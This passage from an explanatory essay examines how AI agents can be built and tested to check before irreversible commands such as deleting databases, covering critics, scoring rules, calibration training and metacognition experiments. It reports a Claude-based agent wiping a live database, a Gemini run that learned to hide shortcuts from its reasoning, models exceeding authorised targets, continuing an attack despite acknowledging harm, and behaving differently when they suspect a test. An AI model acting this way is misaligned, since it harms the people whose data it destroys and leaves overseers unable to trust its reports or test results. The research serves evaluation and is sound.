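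On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interventions never raised a model's average success. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% under the best version, and Qwen-3-8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7%. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. The only statistically clear gain was on ALFWorld, where Qwen's success rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Then

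change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and the intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed 89% of the time. The interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes, so at those rates they help only an agent that would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time. Out of 100 tasks, they would rescue about 10.7 and spoil about 6.2, a net gain of 4.5. At the same rates, an agent that normally failed 40% of the time would have a net loss of about 29 tasks out of 100. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on any intervention. The 56% estimate must rest on few runs, though, since Qwen rarely succeeded.

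Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After its action was undone, it would often abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search, which prompted more interventions. On HotPotQA, Qwen scored 51% with the critic and 49% with equally frequent interruptions at random moments, so the critic's timing made little difference. Even if the program had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by only 4 to 8 points. Running every task twice and keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but that isn't possible when the task is to delete something.

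A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can do little better than chance at choosing when to interrupt, and the reason may be that it has learned which tasks are hard instead of which runs are going wrong. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, investigated this with 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. They scored each problem by how many other models failed it, and this score had an AUROC of 0.92 without using any information from the run itself. Predictors that read the first 20 steps of each run reached only about 0.62, and adding them to information about the problem and the model did not improve the predictions.

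The reason is that 99.66% of the pairs of failed and successful runs behind these AUROCs came from different problems. A predictor can therefore score well by recognising hard problems, but the agent would probably fail a hard problem on a second try too. Retrying helps when a capable model has had a bad run, and Shi and Assunção found no sign that these alarms identify such runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) looks at the same issue by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. It also describes a system that cut token use by 15% to 20% by restarting unpromising runs, though Shi and Assunção note that the restarts raised success by only 0.2 points.

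Interrupting an agent before a destructive command may still be worthwhile. These experiments gave equal weight to rescuing a failing task and spoiling a successful one. Suppose instead that a failure destroys data worth 100 points and a spoiled success loses 1 point. With Qwen's rates on ALFWorld, the break-even failure rate falls from 82% to 0.56 / (100 × 0.12 + 0.56), or about 4.5%. A builder should therefore save interruptions for commands that could do serious damage, and measure how the agent behaves after being interrupted.

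### Grading that rewards guessing

A model's stated confidence is of little use to an outside program if the model claims 99% confidence in everything, and common grading methods encourage such claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right.

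Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. One is SWE-bench, which checks whether a coding agent's change passes a set of tests. An agent that stops because the request is ambiguous gets the same score as one that breaks the program.

The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. When t is 90%, the penalty is 9 points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used the same relation between threshold and penalty in their penalty test, but told the models only the penalty.

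In a later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary grading with grading in which the prompt states the credit for abstaining. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score because it replaced some lucky guesses with abstentions. When the prompt stated the grading, the safeguard raised every model's score, whatever the credit for abstaining. A company that selects models by accuracy alone would therefore reject this safeguard even though it reduces errors.

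When the prompt stated the scoring rules, the models abstained more often if abstaining earned more credit, but they remained overconfident and still answered too often. With thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Penalizing wrong answers teaches a model whether to answer at a particular confidence threshold. An agent faces many thresholds, so it also needs an accurate probability. A proper scoring rule encourages accuracy because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

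Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right, and −q² if it was wrong

The squared part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule long used for weather forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward, right-or-wrong grading | Expected reward with the Brier score |
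|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the confidence a model states doesn't affect its reward. Under the Brier score, a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 60%. If the model reports the true probability p, its expected reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

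Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. A logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but when it is combined with 1 point for a right answer, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.07. The model would do better to deliberately give a wrong answer and state 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, some with the relevant evidence removed. The new reward gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary right-or-wrong training (62.1% versus 63.0%), but a much lower expected calibration error (0.03 versus 0.37). Discrimination was also better, with an AUROC of 0.69 versus 0.50. On six other question sets, ordinary training increased the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward reduced it to 0.21.

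An average error of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar questions is still far too large for deciding whether to delete a database without checking. The Brier score also gives only a weak incentive for accurate confidence estimates in decisions that depend on very high confidence. Stating q when the true probability is p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty. In the earlier example, an agent that claimed 99.995% confidence but was right 95% of the time lost 49.9 points per decision by skipping a check. Training with the Brier score would have added only 0.0025 points to the expected penalty for that claim.

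Developers could address this by rewarding the agent's decisions as well as its stated confidence. In a simulated company, they could give the agent 1 point for deleting a test database, deduct 1,000 for deleting a live one, and deduct 0.1 for each check. The agent would then score highest by checking whenever it was unsure enough to justify the 0.1-point deduction. The training needs many simulated databases, because the agent will rarely receive the large penalty if it rarely encounters a live one.

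Some evidence suggests that training can improve agents' decisions about when to ask for clarification. Matsnev describes SAGE-Agent, by Suri and colleagues, in which a reward weighted by certainty raised a small model's accuracy at seeking clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%. Knowing when to ask is closer to what an agent needs than giving calibrated answers to trivia, although asking a clarifying question is also one of the easiest cautious actions to train.

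### Training on written principles

No set of simulated tasks can include every command an agent will meet, so developers also train models on general principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how Claude's position differs from a human professional's. Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation, and may be unable to stop and consult a colleague. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic concludes that Claude may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high.

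Anthropic does not want Claude to stop at every doubt, since waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It suggests that Claude ask questions while continuing to work, or make its choices easy to reverse. But it wants Claude to take special care before destructive actions, when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This advice is much like the expected-value rule, but without numbers.

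Publishing a principle doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and the agent that destroyed the July database was running on a Claude model. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues studied how to train such principles into older Claude models. Training a model on situations similar to a test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

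So a model can apply what it learned by advising others to its own conduct, and narrow practice can raise a test score without changing much else. An agent trained on hundreds of examples of misplaced Prisma addresses might learn to check Prisma addresses and still wipe a database with another tool. Training it to explain why someone should check before an irreversible step might carry over better. This is a guess, because the study measured misbehaviour in ethical dilemmas, and a well-meaning agent can still fail to notice that it should check.

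### Training the words instead of the conduct

Training can also change how an agent describes its behaviour without improving the behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in open discussion was therefore no evidence of an equal drop in shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

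The same could happen with doubt. Suppose a builder notices an agent writing "this may be the live database" just before it deletes the database, and penalises that combination in training. The agent can avoid the penalty by checking the database's address first, or by leaving out the sentence. Leaving it out takes less effort, but removes a warning that a person or a monitoring program could have used.

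Rewarding expressions of doubt can produce the opposite problem, an agent that hedges about every command but runs them all anyway. The contemplative instructions that Laukkonen and colleagues tested on GPT-4o are open to this objection, because the grading gave credit for acknowledging uncertainty.

Basing the reward only on the agent's commands and their results is safer than also scoring its reasoning. Even then, rewarding every check would teach the agent to list a database's tables and ignore what it finds. In a simulation, the builder can make some of the databases live and give the reward only if the agent deletes the test databases and leaves the live ones alone.

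## Designing a behavioural test without settling consciousness

A builder who has trained an agent to check before acting still has to find out whether the training worked. Asking the agent is a poor test, because training can change what an agent writes about its doubts without changing what it does. Psychologists who study animals face a harder version of this problem, since a monkey can't report its confidence. They let the animal decline some trials and see which ones it declines.

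### Opting out

*Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) describes an experiment on rhesus monkeys that Robert Hampton published in 2001. Many in the field came to regard it as the gold standard. A monkey studied an image on a touch screen and then waited. On some trials it could choose to take a memory test or decline it, and on others it had to take the test. The test was to pick out the studied image from among distractors. A correct choice earned a preferred food, a wrong choice earned nothing, and declining always earned a less preferred food.

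We need the forced trials, in which the monkey cannot decline the test, to interpret the trials in which it can. Suppose that after a long delay a monkey remembers the image half the time and otherwise guesses among four images. It will be right on 62.5% of forced tests. If it declines at random, it will also be right on 62.5% of the tests it chooses to take. But if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will be right on all of them. Hampton's monkeys declined more often after long delays, and after those delays they were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take.

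A monkey could produce the first of these results without consulting its memory, by learning that tests after a long wait usually go badly. That rule would not produce the second result, because it gives no advantage among trials with the same delay, but other cues might. In a later review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton points out that a noise in the room or an itch can distract a monkey, and the monkey may learn to decline the test after such events.

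Hampton calls these public mechanisms, because an onlooker with the same information could predict the animal's success about as well as the animal can. For example, a dolphin in a 1995 study had to tell a 2,100 Hz tone from lower ones, and used a third paddle to avoid the hard trials. The tones on those trials were just below 2,100 Hz, so the dolphin could have learned to press the paddle when it heard them, as it might learn any other response to a sound. A private mechanism instead depends on something only the animal has access to, such as whether a memory comes to mind.

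Experimenters can design the experiment to exclude some public mechanisms. If the animal still declines sensibly when the images or delays are new, it was not relying on the old ones. If it has to decide whether to decline before the test appears, it can't use hesitation over the answers as a cue. This also excludes response competition, in which an animal with no strong inclination towards any answer presses the decline button by default.

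Another explanation is harder to exclude. In 2008, Smith and colleagues described a model in which each possible response has a strength and the animal makes the strongest one. The strength of the correct answer fades with the memory, while the strength of declining stays constant. Simulated animals in this model decline hard trials more often and do better on the tests they choose, although nothing in the model represents the animal's own knowledge. Crystal reports that the model also predicts how Hampton's monkeys behaved with new delays and on trials with no image to remember. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, obtained both patterns in most such tasks from a different model based on familiar principles of learning.

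Crystal had published evidence of metacognition in rats, but decided, because of these models, that it was inconclusive. Other researchers are more confident. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own thinking. They add that people also rely on outside cues when they judge what they know, so an animal's use of such cues does not prove that it lacks metacognition.

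If an agent declines because the right answer is only weakly available to it, its ignorance is making it cautious. That is what its builder wants, even if a psychologist may hesitate to call it metacognition. An agent that reacts to how a task looks is much less useful. If it checks only when a command contains the word "delete", it will not check before running `prisma migrate diff`.

### Two games for language models

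In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted these ideas to 17 language models released between February 2024 and August 2025. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate.

Before the game, the model answers every question on its own. This baseline shows which questions it gets right and, for models whose token probabilities are available, how uncertain it is among the possible answers. The game prompt begins with a record of 50 other questions, including whether the teammate got each one right. The model also sees its own earlier answers to these questions, but not whether they were right. It then gets new questions, one at a time, and is told to earn the team as many correct answers as possible, but is never asked how confident it is.

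The model isn't shown its own score because it might use that instead of its confidence. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim report on the project, describes a version in which models saw their scores. These models delegated more successfully on short factual questions, but they repeatedly cited the scores when explaining their choices.

The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. To separate confidence from a question's surface features, Ackerman controlled for its subject, its length and its share of characters that aren't letters. Depending on the question set, the controls also included the type of answer required or how difficult people had rated the question. For models with token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated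 people would get the question right.

With these factors held constant, many models delegated more often on questions they had got wrong in the baseline test. The relationship was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Baseline uncertainty predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model on multiple-choice questions. Uncertainty therefore accounted for at most about a quarter (the square of 0.5) of the variation in delegation that the controls did not explain.

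A question's surface features often affected delegation at least as much as the model's uncertainty did, and they often led to poor choices. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating the kinds of question they were good at. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly tended to delegate questions whose answer was a person, though its accuracy on them was about average.

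Some models seemed to have useful information and not act on it. OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate, and some models hesitated even when the teammate had been right every time. Grok 3 delegated too readily. It passed questions to a teammate who had got 5 out of 50 right, even as it mentioned the answer it would have given, which was often its baseline answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

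Response competition is a concern here too, because a model choosing between an answer and the delegation symbol may pick the symbol only because no answer stands out. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which selected models first decided whether to answer, then saw the question again before answering. The link between uncertainty and delegation weakened but generally remained.

The explanations Claude Opus 4.1 volunteered show why it makes sense to ignore what models write about themselves. The model hadn't been told its score on the 50 practice questions, but it gave the score as 22% when it was about to delegate and 64% when it was about to answer. It may have been adjusting the number to fit the decision. Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. In most cases, their ratings were more closely related to how the question looked than their delegation decisions were,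 and less closely related to their baseline uncertainty.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question from the baseline test again and told that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It must give a different answer without being shown the earlier one. To do this reliably, it must predict what it would have said and avoid that answer.

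Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. As a control, Ackerman told them that their response had been "lost in transmission", rather than that it was wrong, and asked them to choose again. Suppose a model changes 30% of its answers after this neutral message and 65% after hearing that it was wrong. The increase is 35 points out of a possible 70, for a score of 50%, which is about what the best models scored.

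A model could also raise its score by picking at random, choosing an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Each strategy leaves traces. For example, a model that picks at random will do no better than chance on questions it originally got wrong. Ackerman could check for all three strategies only in models that reveal token probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had scores that none of the three strategies could explain on both multiple-choice question sets. These were not the models that did best at delegating, so anticipating an answer and judging one's confidence in it may be separate skills.

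Newer models tended to do better in both games, and all the models tested are now more than a year old, so uncertainty may guide current models' choices more strongly. Neither game involves irreversible actions. In the Delegate Game, every question counts the same towards the team's total, so it doesn't test whether a model would become more careful if more were at stake.

### Why consciousness can stay an open question

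Neither game depends on whether the model has subjective experiences. The Delegate Game compares how uncertain a model was in one session with what it chose to do in another. If two agents had the same results on every such test but only one was conscious, they would be equally likely to delete the wrong database, and a builder would have to do the same work on both to prevent that.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose evaluating artificial systems for awareness, which they define as the ability to process, store and use information in the service of goal-directed action. This definition is neutral on whether a machine could be conscious. The five provisional dimensions of awareness are spatial, temporal, bodily, metacognitive and agentive. The metacognitive dimension includes judging one's own confidence, seeking more information and opting out. The agentive dimension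 covers recognising and adjusting one's own possible actions. An evaluation produces a profile across the dimensions instead of a single verdict on whether the system is aware.

A coding agent might have a profile with good temporal awareness, because it remembers the order of its steps, but poor metacognitive awareness, because it rarely notices when it is guessing. More awareness isn't always better. Meertens and colleagues cite an experiment on warehouse robots in which the swarm that knew most about both the boxes' locations and its own faults was not the most efficient, which is why their title includes "just aware enough". An agent that works only on disposable databases may have little need to doubt its labels.

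Two of Meertens and colleagues' requirements are particularly useful for testing agents. An evaluation should measure abilities rather than single successes, so it needs a varied set of tasks. It should also apply at any scale, to one robot or a whole swarm. For a coding agent, that means testing the complete product as well as the model inside it. If an outside program forces a check before every deletion, the product may check reliably even though the model alone would not. Meertens and colleagues deliberately leave the specific tasks and measures for others to design.

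### The objection from higher-order theories

On some accounts, a test of metacognition cannot be neutral about consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only when the system represents itself as being in that state. A proponent could argue that an agent that monitors its own uncertainty has at least part of what consciousness requires. Researchers looking for signs of consciousness in animals often consider metacognition for a similar reason, although *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the connection between metacognition and consciousness as actively controversial.

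One reply is that opting out may not involve the kind of self-representation these theories require. Subias and colleagues discuss the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. An animal's uncertainty can make it cautious without the animal representing that it is uncertain. It might also react to a sense of risk or a feeling of anxiety. Opt-out tests can't easily separate these possibilities. Hampton (2019) thinks some monkey metacognition does appear to rest on introspection, but an agent could pass the same tests without introspecting.

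The test would still measure what it was designed to measure even if the agent did represent its own uncertainty. Someone who holds a higher-order theory could reasonably take a good result as some evidence of consciousness, which might affect how people ought to treat the agent. Someone who rejects the theory would not, but both could agree on how often the agent checks before deleting a database.

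Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built agents to test what theories of consciousness predict about behaviour. The agents were small neural networks that moved around a grid, saw one of two faint cues, and later had to report which one they had seen. Each had a small memory, called a workspace, that guided its actions, and a self-model that compressed the workspace's contents and the agent's intended action into a summary. Another component read only that summary and produced a confidence level. On half the trials, confidence above 50% counted as a bet that won 1 point if the agent was right and lost 1 if it was wrong, while lower confidence counted as opting out.

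Phua trained 20 such agents, then replaced each one's self-model summary with zeros and tested it again.

| | Self-model intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Without the self-model, the agents did the task as well as before, but their confidence no longer distinguished right reports from wrong ones. Phua compares this to blindsight, a condition in which people can respond to things they say they can't see. Phua calls the lost ability metacognitive calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination. The altered agents were also poorly calibrated, because they reported about 54% confidence on every trial but were right 88% of the time.

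The experiment shows that an agent can succeed at a task without being able to predict when it is likely to fail. It is much weaker evidence that metacognition requires a self-model. Phua had connected the confidence component only to the self-model, so removing the self-model was bound to make confidence uninformative. A different agent could have computed its confidence directly from the workspace. In one of the 20 agents, the self-model never became useful, and a simple probe on the workspace predicted the agent's success better than the self-model did. Phua had also trained the confidence component using the correct answers, which an agent doesn't have when it is deployed.

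The experiment does not settle the dispute about consciousness. Phua says that the agents are not conscious, but the study assumes this and does not test it. If the premise is right, an agent can have a working self-model and useful confidence without being conscious. A defender of higher-order theories could accept this and say that the self-model was too simple to make the agent conscious, or could deny the premise, and the AUROC of 0.92 is compatible with both replies.

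Under these betting rules, a test can easily miss the loss of metacognition. An agent with a constant confidence of 54% would bet on nearly every trial and, at 88% accuracy, earn about 0.76 points on average. An agent that knew exactly when it was wrong would earn only slightly more, about 0.88. If a wrong bet lost 100 points, betting every time would lose about 11 points on average. A test for agents that can delete databases therefore has to vary the stakes.

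### A crossed test for agents

Suppose a builder wants to know whether an agent checks at the right times when it clears out old test databases. The test can cross two factors, whether the evidence that a database is a test copy is clear and whether deleting it is reversible.

The builder first chooses scores that make checking worthwhile in only one of the four cases. As in earlier examples, deleting a test copy gains 1 point, and a check that is always right loses 0.1. Deleting a live database loses 1 point if there is a working backup and 100 if there isn't. About the labels, 1 in 2,000 is wrong when the evidence is clear and 1 in 20 when it is unclear. The table shows the average damage from deleting without a check.

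| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Unclear evidence | 0.05 | 5 |

Under the expected-value rule, the agent should accept the 0.1 penalty for checking only when the evidence is unclear and the deletion is irreversible. The test needs this penalty because without it the best policy would be to check every time, and an agent that weighed the risks would behave exactly like one that checked out of habit.

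Next, the builder writes the cases so that the agent can't use their wording to tell them apart. In one version, the agent might read that the company's registry lists the database `orders_old` as a test copy. It also reads that an audit found errors in 1 registry label in 2,000 and 1 wiki label in 20, and that last night's backup passed its restore test for `orders_old` but failed it for `reviews_old`. The builder swaps the two error rates to make the evidence unclear, and swaps the two database names in the sentence about backups to make the deletion irreversible. Combining these swaps gives four versions that contain the same words, so the agent can't succeed by reacting to "failed" or to the length of the prompt. The builder also reverses the order of the items in half the cases so that the agent can't rely on position.

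Ackerman had to remove the influence of surface features statistically, which works only for features that someone thought to measure. Using the same words in all four cases also controls for many features that nobody thought to measure. But the agent should still use public information to decide when to check, and an onlooker could reach the same decision from the audit and the backup report. The test therefore measures whether the agent combines the relevant facts, not whether it introspects.

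The four cases must be equally difficult in other respects, so the same command should delete the database in each, after the same number of steps. The builder should also ask separate copies of the agent which labels are reliable and which database has a working backup, because misreading the prompt is a different problem from the one being tested. Asking during the test might prompt the doubt that the builder wants to see arise unprompted. For a similar reason, the four-phase abstention study measured confidence before offering the option to decline.

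The test should present the check as one tool among several, stating how many points each use deducts without suggesting that the agent use it. The builder can raise the deduction in some runs. At 1 point per check, checking is still clearly worthwhile in the unclear, irreversible case, and a sensible agent would keep checking there but almost never elsewhere.

In one task, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, either in full view of an ape or behind a screen, and the ape can bend down to look inside before choosing. Subias and colleagues report that when looking takes more effort, apes look much less often if they saw where the food went, but about as often as before if they didn't. When the food is more attractive, they look more often even if they already know where it is. How much a mistake matters may therefore affect how often an animal checks, which is a good reason to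 vary the stakes and the evidence separately.

The builder should also include runs in which the agent can't check, much as Hampton included trials without a way out. In the unclear, irreversible case, deleting the database is then worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 points, so the agent should not delete it. In the other three cases, it should. An agent that checks at the right times but deletes everything when it can't check has learned to use a particular tool without learning when to hold back.

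### Reading the four rates

Suppose the agent checks at the following rates, which are invented.

| | Reversible | Irreversible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Unclear evidence | 8% | 70% | 62 points |

Irreversibility raises the checking rate by 10 points when the evidence is clear and by 62 points when it is unclear. The difference, 62 − 10 = 52 points, is the interaction. It measures how much more the agent responds to irreversibility when it has reason to be unsure.

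A second agent checks 60% of the time in every case. Its interaction is zero because neither the evidence nor the stakes affect whether it checks. It checks less often than the first agent in the one case where checking matters. It may still look more careful because it checks more than twice as often overall (60% versus 24.5%), but the extra checks all come in the three cases where checking is a waste.

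An agent that responds to both factors can also have an interaction of zero. Suppose a third agent checks 5% of the time when the evidence is clear and the deletion is reversible, 35% when the only problem is unclear evidence, 40% when the only problem is irreversibility, and 70% when both problems are present. Each problem adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is (70 − 40) − (35 − 5) = 0. This agent responds to doubt and irreversibility separately, whereas under the expected-value rule each should matter most when the other is high.

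The interaction measures how doubt and stakes combine, not how good the agent's choices are. If each agent deletes the database whenever it doesn't check, and the four cases are equally common, the first agent loses an average of 0.37 points per case compared with perfect choices, and the second loses 0.52. Nearly all of this loss comes from the dangerous case, which the first agent fails to check 30% of the time. An agent that always checks loses only 0.05 points per case, although its interaction is zero. A builder therefore needs all four rates and their losses as well as the interaction.

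### Why each case needs repeating

A single run of each case would reveal little, even for a very capable model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The worst performance matters more when an agent can destroy a database by missing one check.

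A close variant keeps the facts that matter and changes the rest. The database might hold invoices instead of orders, the label might come from a spreadsheet, or the destructive command might be a schema reset instead of a deletion. The builder should run each variant several times to tell whether an agent that checks 70% of the time overall does so at about that rate in every variant, or always checks in seven variants out of ten and never in the other three. In the first case, there may be no pattern to find, and the simplest remedy is an outside program that enforces the check. In the second, the builder can look for what the three variants have in common, such as a command whose name sounds harmless.

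Repeated runs also let the builder estimate the uncertainty in the interaction. With 100 independent runs in each of the four cases, the 52-point estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so it is clearly above zero. But runs of the same variant are rarely independent. If the 100 runs in each case come from ten variants, and the agent always does the same thing in a given variant, there are only ten independent observations per case and the margin grows to about 42 points. Running fifty variants once each would give a margin of about 19 points with half as many runs, but would not show whether the agent behaves consistently within a variant.

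## Telling well-placed caution from timidity and performance

An agent that checks before deleting a database may be weighing its doubts against the possible damage, or it may be checking for a simpler reason. A builder should test for at least four such reasons.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Comparison to run |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform timidity | Similar checking rates whatever the evidence and stakes | Add safe, reversible cases and deduct more points per check |
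| Reaction to alarming words | Checks follow words like "delete" or "production" | Change the words but not the facts, then the facts but not the words |
| Hedging without effect | More doubt in the text, same commands | Strengthen the evidence of danger and compare the commands |
| Suspicion of a test | More care when something suggests a test | Run the same case with and without such signs |

The crossed test of evidence and reversibility detects most timidity, but an agent that greatly overestimates the danger would also check in every case. If it thinks half of all labels are wrong, checking every time is sensible. If separate copies of the agent can accurately estimate how reliable the labels are, the fault is probably in how the agent uses its estimates.

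To test whether an agent responds to risk or just to alarming words, the builder can pair a harmless command that sounds dangerous with a dangerous one that sounds harmless. For example, the builder might ask the agent to purge an empty scratch folder, and to run `prisma migrate diff` with a live database's address in the shadow-database field, which can erase that database. An agent that checks only before the purge is responding to the wording. Ordinary tests often miss this because dangerous commands usually have alarming names.

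### Doubt that changes only the wording

A hedge helps a developer only if it appears more often when something is wrong. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude Mythos 5, 99% of the model's responses included a statement that it had no way to verify its own introspection. One argument is that training has taught Claude models to perform uncertainty about their inner experience instead of reporting what they believe.

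That is far from proven. The argument relies on an experiment with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, which more often generated claims of having experiences when researchers suppressed features associated with deception. A hedge that never changes can also be true if the model's introspection is equally unreliable every time. But it doesn't help a developer decide what to review, and neither does giving every command the same 95% chance of being safe.

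Hedges can also be informative without affecting what the agent does. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic edited the evidence available to Claude Mythos 5 and restarted it from points in the original transcript. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought the edits had made it more careful.

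The same method can find doubts that do affect actions. When the researchers added clues to Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead with it significantly less often.

### Good conduct when a model suspects a test

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model can recognise a test and act on it without saying so, which means a builder who finds no mention of the word "test" in the model's reasoning can't conclude that the model didn't suspect one.

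The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, compares what the model wrote with signs in its activations that it suspected it was being tested. The internal signs appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% had internal signs only, 0.8% had written suspicion only, 0.3% had both, and 9.4% were unclear.

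The model's output mentioned suspicion of a test in only about 4% of the turns with clear internal signs of it. The internal method also missed most of the turns in which the output did mention it. The two signals overlap about four times as often as they would by chance. Together, these results suggest that the signals measure related things but that neither is reliable enough to use alone.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a model says it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voiced suspicion had little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved in benchmarks. But Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5. A correlation alone wouldn't settle the disagreement, because an implausible scenario can provoke both suspicion and refusal. Another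 study in the same review found that training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer without voicing any suspicion. If that is right, discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test won't remove this effect from the results.

Impressive test results are hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Astra may be better at staying within bounds, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions the result, partly because Astra may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider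 the lack of failures alongside the findings on test awareness. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

A builder can add signs of a test to some runs, remove them from others, and compare how often the agent checks. If it checks 90% of the time with the signs and 30% without them, its test score is a poor guide to how it will behave at work. If the rates are equal, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have suspected a test in both versions. The builder can then compare the test with records of real use, or edit the model's activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently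 when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave in tests as it did with real users.

### Mistaking a real situation for a simulation

An agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is grading its conduct. But the suspicion can also make it less careful, because if it thinks the exercise is simulated, it may conclude that nothing it breaks is real.

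In the earlier example without a backup, deleting a database without checking lost 50 points on average, and checking first lost 0.1. If losses in a simulation don't count, the agent should multiply those 50 points by the chance that the situation is real. Skipping the check is then better only if that chance is below 0.2%, so an agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should still check.

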